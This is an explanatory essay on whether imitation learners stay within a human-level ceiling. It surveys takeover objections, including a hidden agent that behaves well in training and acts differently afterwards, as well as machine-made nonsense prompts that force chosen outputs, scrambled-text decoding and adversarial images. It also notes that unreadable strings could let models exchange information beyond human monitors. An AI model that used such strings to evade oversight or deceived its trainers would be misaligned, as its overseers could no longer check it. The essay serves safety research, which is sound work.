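# What a human would do on inputs no human would ever receive

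## Imitation targets and the human-level ceiling

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, developers train a system to act as people do. They train it on recorded human behaviour, called the human record, such as questions paired with people's answers, road conditions paired with drivers' movements, and openings of texts paired with the words their authors wrote next. The system is called an imitation learner, or imitator, and the response (or spread of responses) it should match on a given input is its imitation target. Large language models begin as imitators because developers first train them to predict the next word of mostly human-written text. Developers then usually train them further by other methods.

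Some researchers in AI safety regard imitation as one of the less dangerous ways to build a capable system. People have limited abilities and mostly ordinary wishes, so a good copy of a person should have both. The human-level ceiling is the claim that an imitator of people will not do what people could not or would not do. This claim is easy to understand for everyday inputs, but its meaning is much less clear for a string of gibberish, a document of a billion pages, or a message designed to manipulate its reader. An imitator will produce some output for such an input whether or not there is a fact about what a human would have done.

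### Training an imitator

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the most direct defence of the ceiling and describes the usual training procedure. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters. During training, the network receives a context from the human record and returns a probability for each action the person might have taken. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the network gives more probability to the action the person took. After many such adjustments, Cohen and Hutter write, the developers use the network to predict what people would do "in arbitrary contexts". These can include contexts that never occurred in the human record.

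An earlier online post by Cohen, *Just Imitate Humans?*, sketches a way to collect the record deliberately. A group of people live in a house with a computer. The experimenters show them images, videos and audio files and log what they type. The keystrokes are the actions, and whatever appears between keystrokes is the input. The learner selects the most probable explanation of the group's behaviour, and the developers freeze it once they are satisfied.

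*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, compares two ways to score an imitator. The first uses the logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the human's actual answer. In the second, another system, the distinguisher, judges whether an answer came from the imitator or the human, and the imitator earns points when the distinguisher judges wrongly. The distinguisher can catch an imitator that fails at Sudoku puzzles people always solve, but it can miss a secret message hidden in a photo of a cat drawing. The logarithmic score avoids this problem but gives little sense of how bad an imitator is in absolute terms. Both methods compare the imitator with a person only on inputs for which someone has a person's answer.

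### The argument for a ceiling

An older form of the argument comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In Arbital's *Against mimicry* he considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out an elaborate scheme to seize power unless the user would hatch one too. (Christiano went on to argue that the copycat has serious flaws.)

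In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, a system that took total control over humanity and then let everyone die would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human". No human has ever gained such control, and very few people who did would go on to accept human extinction. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it is unlikely to behave this way. Cohen and Hutter think this shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, which would be safe, so in their view anyone who predicts catastrophe should explain carefully how that push would fail.

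The first step depends on what people can do, and the second on what they want. Nobody has taken over the world, but nobody has had a workable way to do it either, so the history is much better evidence about human ability than about human restraint.

Most of the paper answers six objections, and five of them concern something that might arise inside the imitator:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) worried that accurate prediction requires choices about where to direct attention, and that the part making those choices would seek power in order to predict better.
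- In Christiano's objection (2016), the imitator takes seriously the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, complete with well-timed "mistakes" that serve their interests.
- David Krueger (2019) suggested that pursuing a goal optimally is simpler to describe than pursuing it as a human would, so that a learner might pick up the optimal version.
- A second objection from Yudkowsky (2023) has a planning routine, present because people plan, start planning on its own account.
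- From Evan Hubinger and co-authors (2019) comes the idea of a hidden agent that imitates well in training so that it can act differently afterwards.

Only the objection drawn from Gwern Branwen (2022) depends on a particular input. Someone gives the imitator the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI on the verge of taking over, and the imitator continues the story by taking over. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author does not know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would describe the fictional takeover in broad strokes and contain no plan that would work in the real world. The reply seems right for this input, but a story opening is a very ordinary one. People write them constantly, and it is clear what they do next. None of the six objections concerns gibberish, oversized inputs or inputs designed to manipulate.

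Their answer to Krueger comes closest to covering strange inputs. They argue that a model that acts like a human in most contexts and like an optimal planner in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome", and that a learner that prefers simple explanations should pass it over. This is a claim about inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. It gives a reason to expect human behaviour to carry over to new inputs, but only if there is a human way of behaving on those inputs.

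### What training leaves open

Write P(x) for the probability of an input x in the human record and P(a,x) for the probability that x occurs and the person responds with a. The probability of the response given the input is then

P(a|x) = P(a,x) / P(x).

When P(x) = 0, the right-hand side is zero divided by zero, so the formula gives no value. Formal work on language models treats this as routine. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) defines a distribution over completions of a text's opening only if that opening has probability above zero. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), in a proof that a language model can always be built from next-symbol probabilities, notes that after an opening of probability zero those probabilities "can be arbitrarily defined". The choice doesn't affect the probability of a whole text, because that probability is a product of next-symbol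 probabilities and one of the earlier factors is already zero.

The training score has the same blind spot. Let Q(a|x) be the probability the imitator gives to a. The distance between human and imitator on x is usually the KL divergence,

D(x) = Σ P(a|x) · ln [ P(a|x) / Q(a|x) ], summed over the responses a,

which comes out in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals zero only if the two distributions match. Training on the logarithmic score pushes down the average of D(x), with each input weighted by P(x). An input with P(x) = 0 has no weight. Two imitators that agree on every input in the record and differ wildly everywhere else receive exactly the same score.

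Most possible inputs never appear in the training data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty words, and any record contains only a tiny fraction of them. Imitators cope because most new inputs resemble old ones, and inductive bias lets them generalize from old to new. For example, a new question about lentils resembles many earlier questions about lentils. When an input resembles nothing in the training data, the output depends on the quirks of the network, and the training score gives no assurance about it.

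If an input has a small positive probability, a bound on the average divergence constrains the imitator only weakly on that input. Suppose the average is at most 10⁻⁶ nats, which would be a very close imitation. An input of probability 10⁻⁹ adds only 10⁻⁹ × D(x) to the average, so its divergence D(x) can be as large as 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁹ = 1,000 nats. If a person would certainly give one particular reply to that input, a divergence of 1,000 nats means the imitator gives the same reply with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴. In general, an average bound of ε allows a divergence of up to ε / P(x) on a single input, which grows without limit as the input becomes rarer.

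Even a smaller allowance than that would permit bad behaviour. KL divergence measured in this direction heavily penalises an imitator for leaving out things people do, but only lightly for adding things people never do. Suppose that on some input an imitator acts like the person half the time and does something wholly inhuman the other half. Its divergence on that input is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so an average allowance of 10⁻⁶ nats would permit this behaviour on about one input in 700,000. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that using KL divergence to keep a second system close to an imitator does not reliably control that system when the imitator is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs many hypotheses about the person.

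How much this matters depends on where the inputs come from. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argued that an imitator only has to model people in the scenarios they will actually be in. He has a point if the inputs in use come from the same source as the record, because a one-in-a-billion failure then occurs about once in a billion queries. But an attacker who finds the bad input can send it every time, and the imitator's own earlier outputs may lead it into situations that no recorded person was ever in. The more demanding worst-case standard requires a system to behave acceptably even on the single most damaging input, and a bound on the average doesn't guarantee this.

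### Conditioning on an input and handing it to a person

"What would a human do on x?" can mean either what follows x in the human record or what a person would do if given x. If x never occurs in the record, the first question has no answer, because it is about frequencies. The second can still have one, because it is about the result of an experiment, even if nobody ever runs it. Very likely no one has been asked to add 482,917,306 and 775,038,419, but we know what a careful person with a pencil would write down.

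Philosophers of probability have debated a closely related distinction. Most textbooks treat the ratio formula above as the definition of conditional probability. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) argues that the formula is at best a partial account of an idea people already had. Hájek's simplest case is a coin you believe to be fair. The probability that it lands heads, given that he tosses it fairly, is one half. But you know nothing about whether he will toss it, and you may reasonably leave that event without a probability. Both terms of the ratio are then undefined, while the conditional probability is plainly one half. In another case, someone picks a point at random on a perfect sphere. Given that the point lies on the equator, it lies in the western hemisphere with probability one half, but the ratio is undefined because the equator has no area and so has probability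 zero. Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion and that unconditional probability should be explained in terms of it.

Not everyone agrees. Easwaran's survey *Conditional Probabilities* names Hájek as perhaps the most prominent defender of that position. Myrvold's *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2014) reviews the pitfalls and finds that probabilities conditional on zero-probability propositions are mostly "more trouble than they are worth".

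The coin is the more useful of the two cases for imitation, and using it does not require taking a side on what is basic. The answer of one half comes from a fact about the coin that holds whether or not anyone tosses it. A person is like the coin to the extent that they have a settled disposition to respond to x, so there can be a fact about how they would respond even if no response was ever recorded. Hájek's argument works because the description of the coin already includes how it behaves when tossed. For some inputs nothing comparable is true of a person, so the argument does not show that every input has an answer.

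The answer for the equator depends on the shape of the strips used to approximate it. Strips of even width give one half as they shrink to the equator, but strips that are wider in the west than in the east shrink to the same equator and give more than one half. An imitator faces a similar difficulty when it extends its behaviour from recorded inputs to an unrecorded one, because the result depends on which recorded inputs count as close.

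Even when both questions have answers, the answers can differ. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) compared people's answers with a model's for 40 grocery products, varying the price of each in 11 steps from zero to twice the normal price. About 1,000 people, recruited to represent the US population, said whether they would buy each product at a randomly drawn price. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was asked nearly the same question 50 times for each product and price. People's demand fell as the price rose, while the model's rose at first and then fell.

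Further prompts suggested the reason. When the researchers raised the stated price, the model also filled in higher values for what the customer had paid last time and what the rival product cost. That inference is sound in ordinary records, where expensive items tend to appear together, but in the experiment the price was random and carried no such information. The model had in effect answered the record question instead of the handing question the researchers were asking.

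GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and had training beyond pure imitation, so the curve is weak evidence about current systems. The explanation should still apply to later models, because a perfect predictor of the record would draw the same inference from the same ambiguous prompt. Describing simulated customers in more detail helped only partly. Describing the experiment's design in the prompt brings the two questions closer together, and this helped across all the models Gui and Toubia tested. That remedy requires someone who knows how the input came about and is willing to tell the imitator, which most attackers would not do.

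### Four kinds of trouble with a target

Sometimes a human response exists but was never recorded, as with the nine-digit sum. The target is clear, and the only issue is whether the imitator generalises to it, which one could test by asking a person and comparing the answers.

What a human would do often depends on unstated response conditions: which person responds, how they receive the input, how long they have, and which replies they may give. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano asked what it would mean for a user to be "in the AI's situation", and proposed imagining the user operating the AI by remote control, with outputs in exactly the same format as the AI's. That specifies the possible replies but not the other conditions. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes a parallel problem in experiments that edit prompts, where "the effect" of a variable on a model's output is undefined until one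 fixes the exact wording that carries the variable. The paper's three solutions also apply here: one can specify the conditions until the remaining variation stops mattering, vary them and show that the response is stable, or settle for an average over a stated range of conditions. Without one of these, two people can disagree about what a human would do and both be right, because they are assuming different conditions.

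An input can also be too large for a person to take in. Reading a billion pages at a page a minute, without sleep, would take about 1,900 years. Someone given such a document might skim the first chapter or refuse to read it, but they would be responding only to a fragment or to its length. One could instead ask what an idealised reader with unlimited time and memory would say, but the imitation target would then depend partly on how that reader was defined. The philosopher Saul Kripke pressed this difficulty for sums too large for anyone to carry out.

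In cases of manipulation, it may be clear what the human would do. If a con artist's message persuades a person to send money, a perfect imitator of that person sends the money too. Better training data will not fix this, because the imitator already matches the person's response, and that response is bad. Commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* raised the more general worry that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that faithful imitations of them would not be safe there either.

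### Three readings of the ceiling

On the strictest reading, the input-by-input ceiling, the imitator stays close to the person's own response on every input. Of the three readings, only this one needs a target on every input, so it has all the problems just described. It is undefined where no response exists and ambiguous where nobody has fixed the response conditions, and under manipulation an imitator can satisfy it perfectly and still do harm. Cohen and Hutter's description of an imitator that nobody can tell apart from a human comes close to this reading, at least if the judge may pick any test input.

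The output-range ceiling is the claim that every output is one that some person would produce with non-negligible probability in some situation, even if that situation doesn't involve the same input. The probability threshold is needed because a person can type any string. Someone pressing keys at random on a fifty-key keyboard would type a given thousand-character text with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹, which is above zero, so without a threshold the ceiling would exclude nothing.

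The threshold is also hard to choose. Any particular thousand-character email is extremely improbable. If each character carries about one bit of information, the email's probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹. A fixed cut-off for individual strings would either forbid ordinary emails or admit a lot of nonsense. It makes more sense to set the threshold for kinds of outcome, such as "the text contains a working attack on a power grid". In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove roughly this sort of guarantee for one special kind of imitator. If an event would have been unlikely with the human demonstrator acting throughout, the guarantee limits how likely it can be with the imitator acting instead.

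Staying in the human range still guarantees little. People often type "Approved", but it can be a catastrophic reply to the wrong request. The range can also exclude what one wants. Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and otherwise knocks them over, and a robot that needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as a person does. The divergence from the robot's behaviour to the human's is about 3 nats if the robot always fails and infinite if it ever stacks the blocks slowly, so the closest imitation fails every time. Cohen replied, in the discussion of his own proposal, that such failures come from too little data or a poor learning method, and that wanting the task done regardless amounts to wanting a safe general AI, which nobody yet knows how to build. That is a fair reply about what imitation is for, but it implies that an imperfect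 imitator can stay within human behaviour and be useless.

If the ceiling is a limit on ability, no output takes more skill than a person has. Applying this limit doesn't require an imitation target for each input, since one can judge the skill in an output whatever prompted it. It does require a measure of skill and a decision about whose skill counts, which can change the limit considerably. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the capability of the people in the training data, whereas a model that predicts people might produce the work of someone more able than anyone it has seen, if a prompt implies that such a person exists. Even then, the limit would be what "any conceivable human" could do, which may be a good deal higher than what anyone has done. The limit also applies only to single outputs, so many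 imitators together might do what no single person could. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposed running very many imitators at much faster than human speed, in the hope that together they could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Cohen and Hutter's reply about the superintelligence story relies on a limit of ability, that the story's author cannot write a plan that works. Their observation that no human has ever controlled the world also relies largely on ability. Their other premise, that hardly anyone would accept extinction, is about what people would choose, so it constrains an imitator only on inputs where the imitator tracks human choices. On an input with no human response to track, any remaining safety has to come from the imitator being unable to do the damage.

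## Gibberish that models answer and people cannot read

One would expect a language model trained on English to do better with an English prompt than with nonsense. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found the opposite. They had two small models from the OPT family complete facts, such as which continent Lavoisier Island belongs to. These models had only ever learned to predict text, so they come close to pure imitators. With a sensible phrase as the prompt, the larger model gave the right answer 28.8% of the time. With a machine-made string of five tokens that meant nothing in English, it was right 46.1% of the time. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads text.)

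Part of this gap is less surprising given that a computer program selected the nonsense strings because they worked, while people wrote the sensible phrases to make sense. At least one string also contained a hint, the name of a continent. Scores varied widely around the averages, with 95% of the sensible phrases scoring between 10% and 78%, and 95% of the nonsense strings between 15% and 83%. Still, a model that had learned to reproduce English responded well to text that almost no writer of English would produce. Kervadec and colleagues say they have not explained this.

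The researchers found that nonsense prompts and sensible phrases tended to activate different internal units in the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and only 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. The nonsense also had about 75 times the perplexity of the sensible phrases, where perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. In the smaller model, the units most typical of sensible phrases responded to ordinary words such as "does" and "why", while those most typical of nonsense responded more to programming terms and stray symbols. This contrast was weaker in the larger model. When the researchers repeated the search on networks with random parameters, the resulting strings almost never produced a right answer, so the effect comes from training.

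The best prompts, at 58.0%, contained no tokens. They were numbers fed into the model where words would normally enter. Such a prompt has no written form, so nobody could show it to a person, and "what would a human do?" has no answer. Developers can avoid this case by accepting only text, but the nonsense strings are harder to avoid because anyone can type them.

### Strings that produce a chosen sentence

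Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tested whether nonsense could make a model write a sentence chosen in advance. For each of 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, a program searched for a 20-token string that would make the model write that sentence exactly. It succeeded for 30% to 71% of the sentences, depending on which of four open chat models was used. News headlines and lines from office emails were harder, at 13% to 44%. Harmful sentences were no harder to produce than harmless ones. One successful string led Vicuna to write that Marouane Chamakh is a former professional footballer who played as a forward. On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and strings with more of them were not noticeably more successful.

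Removing or replacing a single token stopped more than 70% of the successful strings from working, and removing the punctuation stopped 97%.

This fragility shows that the model fails to imitate people, even if nobody can say what the correct human response is. A person who can't read a string can't read it with one token missing either, and will presumably respond to both versions similarly. Suppose the model writes the chosen sentence with probability 0.9 given the full string and 0.1 given the shortened one. If a person would write that sentence with the same probability p in both cases, the model is off by at least 0.4 on one of the two strings, whatever p is. In practice p is close to zero, so the model is off by nearly 0.9 on the full string.

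Some of the failed strings got a much more human reply. One was meant to elicit a line from an email, but LLaMA 2, a chat model from Meta, replied that the text "appears to be a cryptic message" and went on to interpret it, as a puzzled person might. Cherepanova and Zou say that chat models typically respond to a completely random string by saying that the question makes no sense. So the models could give the puzzled reply, and the successful strings bypassed it.

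Developers have long since replaced all of these models. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of the effect in somewhat newer and larger ones. They turned short passages into noisy strings and asked the models questions about them in plain English. On facts about made-up entities, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) scored 88% with the noisy version and 98% with the original. On 100 easy maths problems, it scored 53% and 95%. They had used two much smaller models to search for the strings, so the strings do not depend on the quirks of one network.

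These strings still keep some of the original words, and Duan and colleagues show that models give those words more weight and partly restore their order. When the researchers excluded the original words, performance dropped sharply. One string, about a rise in a share price, contains the company's name, the word "stock" and the figure 20%. A patient reader might work out a good deal from that, but there seems to be no study that compares how people and models reply to the same machine-made strings. There is also little evidence on the strongest models of 2026.

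### What people do with meaningless text

Someone who receives gibberish can ask for a repeat, guess, refuse to answer or find some meaning in it. Their choice depends heavily on the situation. On the phone, people say "sorry?". In a multiple-choice test they guess, as they do in experiments that make them pick a label for an unreadable image. A clerk whose job is to log every message might copy the string out.

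The best recent data on human responses concern a milder kind of nonsense, odd sentences made of real words. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) drew 200 sentences from five collections that other researchers assembled as implausible, impossible or meaningless. Sixteen online workers rated them from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"). By these ratings, only 45.5% of the sentences were pure nonsense, and the share fell to 24.5% after the workers read a short context written by a language model. Both workers who rated "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" first gave it a 1. Its rating rose to 6 when the context described lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run.

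People readily find meaning in text that looks like a sentence, so it is often wrong to predict that they would just call it meaningless. They also disagree widely about it, and the correlation between raters was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Even for a simple rating, a model imitating people would have to reproduce a wide spread of responses.

Two small language models rated the sentences as less sensible than people did, whereas the reverse happens with machine-made strings. Olsen and Padó suggest that the raters, who saw sentences alternately with and without a context, may have got into the habit of imagining a context when none was given. If so, the layout of the questionnaire affected their ratings.

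"I cannot read this" is the natural candidate for a target response to meaningless strings. It is true and harmless, and most people would probably say something like it. Developers could add such responses to the human data by showing people thousands of random strings and recording what they type, much as *Just Imitate Humans?* proposed for ordinary material. The training score would then cover these inputs.

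Chat models already tend to give the puzzled reply to random strings, so the main problem is the rare string on which that tendency fails. Extra training may not fix those failures. Cherepanova and Zou tried their method on a version of LLaMA 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Nonsense strings still got this model to produce 36% of 60 sentences of Harry Potter facts, compared with 66% for the original model. The training had made the material harder to elicit but had not removed it.

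The boundary of unreadable text is also unclear. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) puts instructions that are 65% to 90% gibberish before graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Anyone taking such a test would ignore the gibberish and answer the question. Whether text is readable also depends on how long the reader has. A message in a simple cipher looks like gibberish at first, but a person may be able to decode it in an afternoon.

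### Scrambled and invented words

Some text that looks unreadable still carries a message. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters of every word in 418 sentences from recent news, so that "Jon Rahm won" became "oJn amRh wno". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reversed 95% of the scrambling, measured in single-character edits. When answering questions about scrambled passages, it kept 87.8% of the advantage that readable text has over random letters. Other models did fairly well when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but much worse when those letters were scrambled too.

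Cao and colleagues write that full scrambling is often hard for people too, though they did not test any people. Many people could probably solve these anagrams with a pencil and enough time. If so, GPT-4 was faster than a person would be, but whether it went beyond a human response depends on how much time the person is given.

Invented words are a harder test. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in ordinary passages with made-up ones, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean that someone ate a bagel or bought a book. When the sentence appeared in a whole paragraph of similar nonsense, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

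Other results were mixed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro restored most of a passage on US federal law in which BLANK replaced every content word. It recovered the name Massachusetts, though it turned the labels on hearing aids into warnings on cigarette packets. The blanks gave no clue to that name, so the model had probably seen the case or the passage before. Given a nonsense version of a forum post about whether a Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw, a model produced a fluent question about the safety of MSG in the United States. After a hint, it changed the topic to Dutch smoked beef, which was closer. Someone who saw only the output could not have told that it was wrong.

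Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas write that the feat "appears to be beyond what people can do", but they report no test of people on the same passages. They also argue that people use the same underlying process. English readers can tell from the grammar that "dwushed" is something a man did, and they can read "if yuo cna raed tihs" without much trouble. On this view, models either have learned more such patterns than any individual or make better use of the same ones.

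*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the idea that decoding invented words is an extension of ordinary reading. It found that the units that matter for ordinary English overlap significantly with those that matter for Jabberwocky sentences, whereas Kervadec and colleagues found separate routes for machine-made prompts. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests models on writing, rather than reading, a form of English whose nouns, verbs or function words are invented.

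People can get better at this with practice, at least if they can experiment. In *The Gostak*, a text game written largely in invented words, players learn the vocabulary by trying commands. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas print a transcript in which a model tries "inspect", which the game rejects, and then "vorl", which works. After ten minutes the model had a list of tentative definitions. Someone who saw a single page of this game would probably say they couldn't read it, but might be playing it reasonably well an hour later.

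### Whether decoding breaks the ceiling

The input-by-input ceiling fails on machine-generated strings that make a model output a chosen sentence. A person who read 20 tokens of gibberish would not reply with a particular fact about a footballer under any plausible response conditions. For scrambled and invented words, whether the ceiling holds depends on the conditions. A model that restores the text immediately is unlike a hurried reader, but may be quite like a determined reader who has several hours.

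None of these experiments contradicts the output-range ceiling, because the models produced names of continents, sentences from Wikipedia and passages of ordinary English, all of which people write. Cherepanova and Zou also tried to make models produce random strings of tokens, and succeeded less than 3% of the time. So it was fairly easy to control what these models wrote within the range of human text, but hard to push them outside it.

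The ability ceiling is harder to judge. Writing "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament" takes no unusual skill; the skill lies in recovering that sentence from the scrambled version. For tasks like this, the ceiling therefore has to apply to the input and output together, which makes strange inputs more of a problem for it than they first seemed. Restoring Jabberwocky text may well exceed the ceiling, but only a test on people could establish that. Responding to the nonsense strings of Cherepanova and Zou probably doesn't exceed it. No method of reading would extract the footballer sentence from its string, so a model that produces it is reacting to an accident of its training rather than solving a problem that people can't.

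Models trained to imitate people can read some text better than people can, probably because they learn to predict what follows an input in human text, which can differ from what a person would do if handed that input. Suppose a badly scanned page contains a garbled paragraph followed by a clear one. The writer of the clear paragraph knew what the garbled one had said, so a model that can decode the garbled text will predict the clear text better. Training rewards this decoding whether or not any human reader could do it. The results of Duan and colleagues fit this explanation, because two models without any chat training, given eight worked examples, still solved 38% and 42% of the noisy maths problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the originals.

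Reading garbled text seems harmless in itself, and a defender of the ceiling can point out that calculators also exceed human ability without being dangerous. But the safety argument depends on inferring from "no person could do this" that "a good imitation of a person won't do it", and that inference would fail here for a skill nobody set out to teach. Although one harmless exception doesn't show that dangerous ones exist, it does mean that the inference needs separate support for each dangerous skill, such as planning an attack, where the record may or may not reward doing better than people.

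The nonsense strings raise a more practical worry, even when the output is harmless. People often supervise a model by reading its inputs, and this check fails when a working instruction looks like junk. Kervadec and colleagues point out that models might also exchange information with each other more efficiently in such strings than in English. If people need to follow those exchanges, they write, developers will have to keep the models from drifting into a language nobody can read.

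## Altered images and the conditions under which people see them

Most people can say at once what a photograph shows, so photographs seem to give an imitator a much clearer target than gibberish does. An image classifier is a simple imitator, a neural network that learns from pictures people have labeled, with words such as "dog" or "spider", and then labels new pictures. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a classifier mislabel it. In a well-known example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon.

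Calling that label wrong requires a standard for the right one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) count a label as wrong if it differs from the one people gave the original picture, assuming that the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows. They point out that the standard can't be whatever people say about the altered picture, because then nobody could ever fool a person. Most researchers also assumed that people would still see the panda, and Elsayed and colleagues tested whether people do.

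### Pictures built to mislead people

The usual way to make an adversarial image requires access to the network's parameters. A program works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, changes the pixels accordingly and repeats. Nobody can do this with a brain, but images altered to fool one network often fool others, especially if they were made to fool several at once. Elsayed and colleagues therefore made theirs using ten networks together. They added a filter to each network that blurs the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does, to keep the program from relying on detail that people would miss. The images fooled two other networks, which had not been used to make them, 57% to 89% of the time.

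Thirty-eight people then saw the pictures for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of random patterns. They pressed one of two buttons to label each picture, such as "cat" or "dog". The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, which was enough to notice but generally not enough to mislead someone with unlimited time.

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals, but this proves little on its own because any smudge makes a briefly seen picture harder to recognize. The researchers therefore also tested pictures with the same pattern added upside down. The flipped pattern disturbs the picture just as much but has almost no effect on networks. Most participants did worse with the upright pattern, including 22 of the 35 who sorted cats and dogs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine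 perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and estimates that the upright pattern raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

This check can't rule out that the upright pattern happened to cover the ears or snout that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one fell elsewhere. So the researchers added trials on which both answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane and have to answer "cat" or "dog". The pattern pushed networks towards "cat" on half of these trials and towards "dog" on the other half. If the patterns only degraded the image, people would answer "dog" with the same probability b whichever way the pattern pushed. They would then pick the targeted animal with probability ½b + ½(1 − b) = ½, even if they generally preferred one answer. But they picked the targeted class significantly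 more than half the time, for both animals and vegetables, which loss of image quality can't explain.

However, the shift was small. Elsayed and colleagues plot it without giving figures, and Feng puts it at 1 to 5 percentage points in informal reading notes. It was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

### Longer views and stronger alterations

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, objected that the results depended on "the strong assumption of time-limited human". Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit. They let people view two altered versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The alterations were also much smaller, at 2 to 16 brightness levels.

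In one of these experiments, 389 people compared two altered versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one version pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The question was either which looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. People's answers to the same pair changed with the question, so they weren't just choosing the clearer picture. On average, they agreed with the networks 5 to 7 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

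With the smallest alterations, people agreed with the networks 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the pictures. When people labelled single altered pictures, they made few errors even at 16 levels. So unhurried viewers still saw an omelette, but with a very slight lean towards "cat" that was detectable only because hundreds of people answered a question about it.

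In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) obtained far larger effects. They made their alterations with networks that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist altered pictures by training it on them with the correct labels. The alterations that still fool such a network often look meaningful to people. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest alterations in the main range, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the researchers designed alterations to make people see a particular animal, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

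The researchers measured the size of a change to a picture as the square root of the summed squared changes to its 150,528 colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. They focused on sizes up to 30. A change of size 30, spread evenly, alters each value by 30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 of 255 brightness levels. Random changes of that size leave people's answers largely unchanged. Two different photographs typically differ by about 130.

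Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people stopped naming the original animal. This suggests that the errors are not limited to the briefest glimpses, although 800 milliseconds is still short. It is also unclear whether these people were mistaken. If most viewers call an altered picture of a dog a frog, perhaps it now looks more like a frog, and a classifier that answers "frog" is imitating them well. Elsayed and colleagues could rely on unhurried viewers to decide what their own pictures showed. They note that anyone who wants to fool unhurried viewers too will need a better standard of truth than human labels.

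Later evidence is mixed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal demonstration in which an audience labeled two altered pictures from a short list of options. They mostly called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the classifier did, although no pixel had changed by more than 8 levels.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a much more careful test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two adversarially trained networks give opposite labels, and 60 people chose between those labels without a time limit. Each answer had to disagree with one of the two networks, but a network that classified pictures as people do could still have matched people's answers on most of its pictures. The four networks each matched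 those answers only 49% to 51% of the time, whereas the majority view of the other participants predicted them 85% to 87% of the time. Seventeen other networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

Adversarially trained networks can therefore be used to find alterations that sway people, but they still classify many unusual pictures differently from people. In this experiment, the response conditions were fixed and the human answer was fairly definite, but the networks still failed to match it. Reznik and colleagues add that individual people may have weak spots as peculiar as a network's, which are hard to find because experimenters can't easily run the same search on a person.

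### Picking the machine's label from a list

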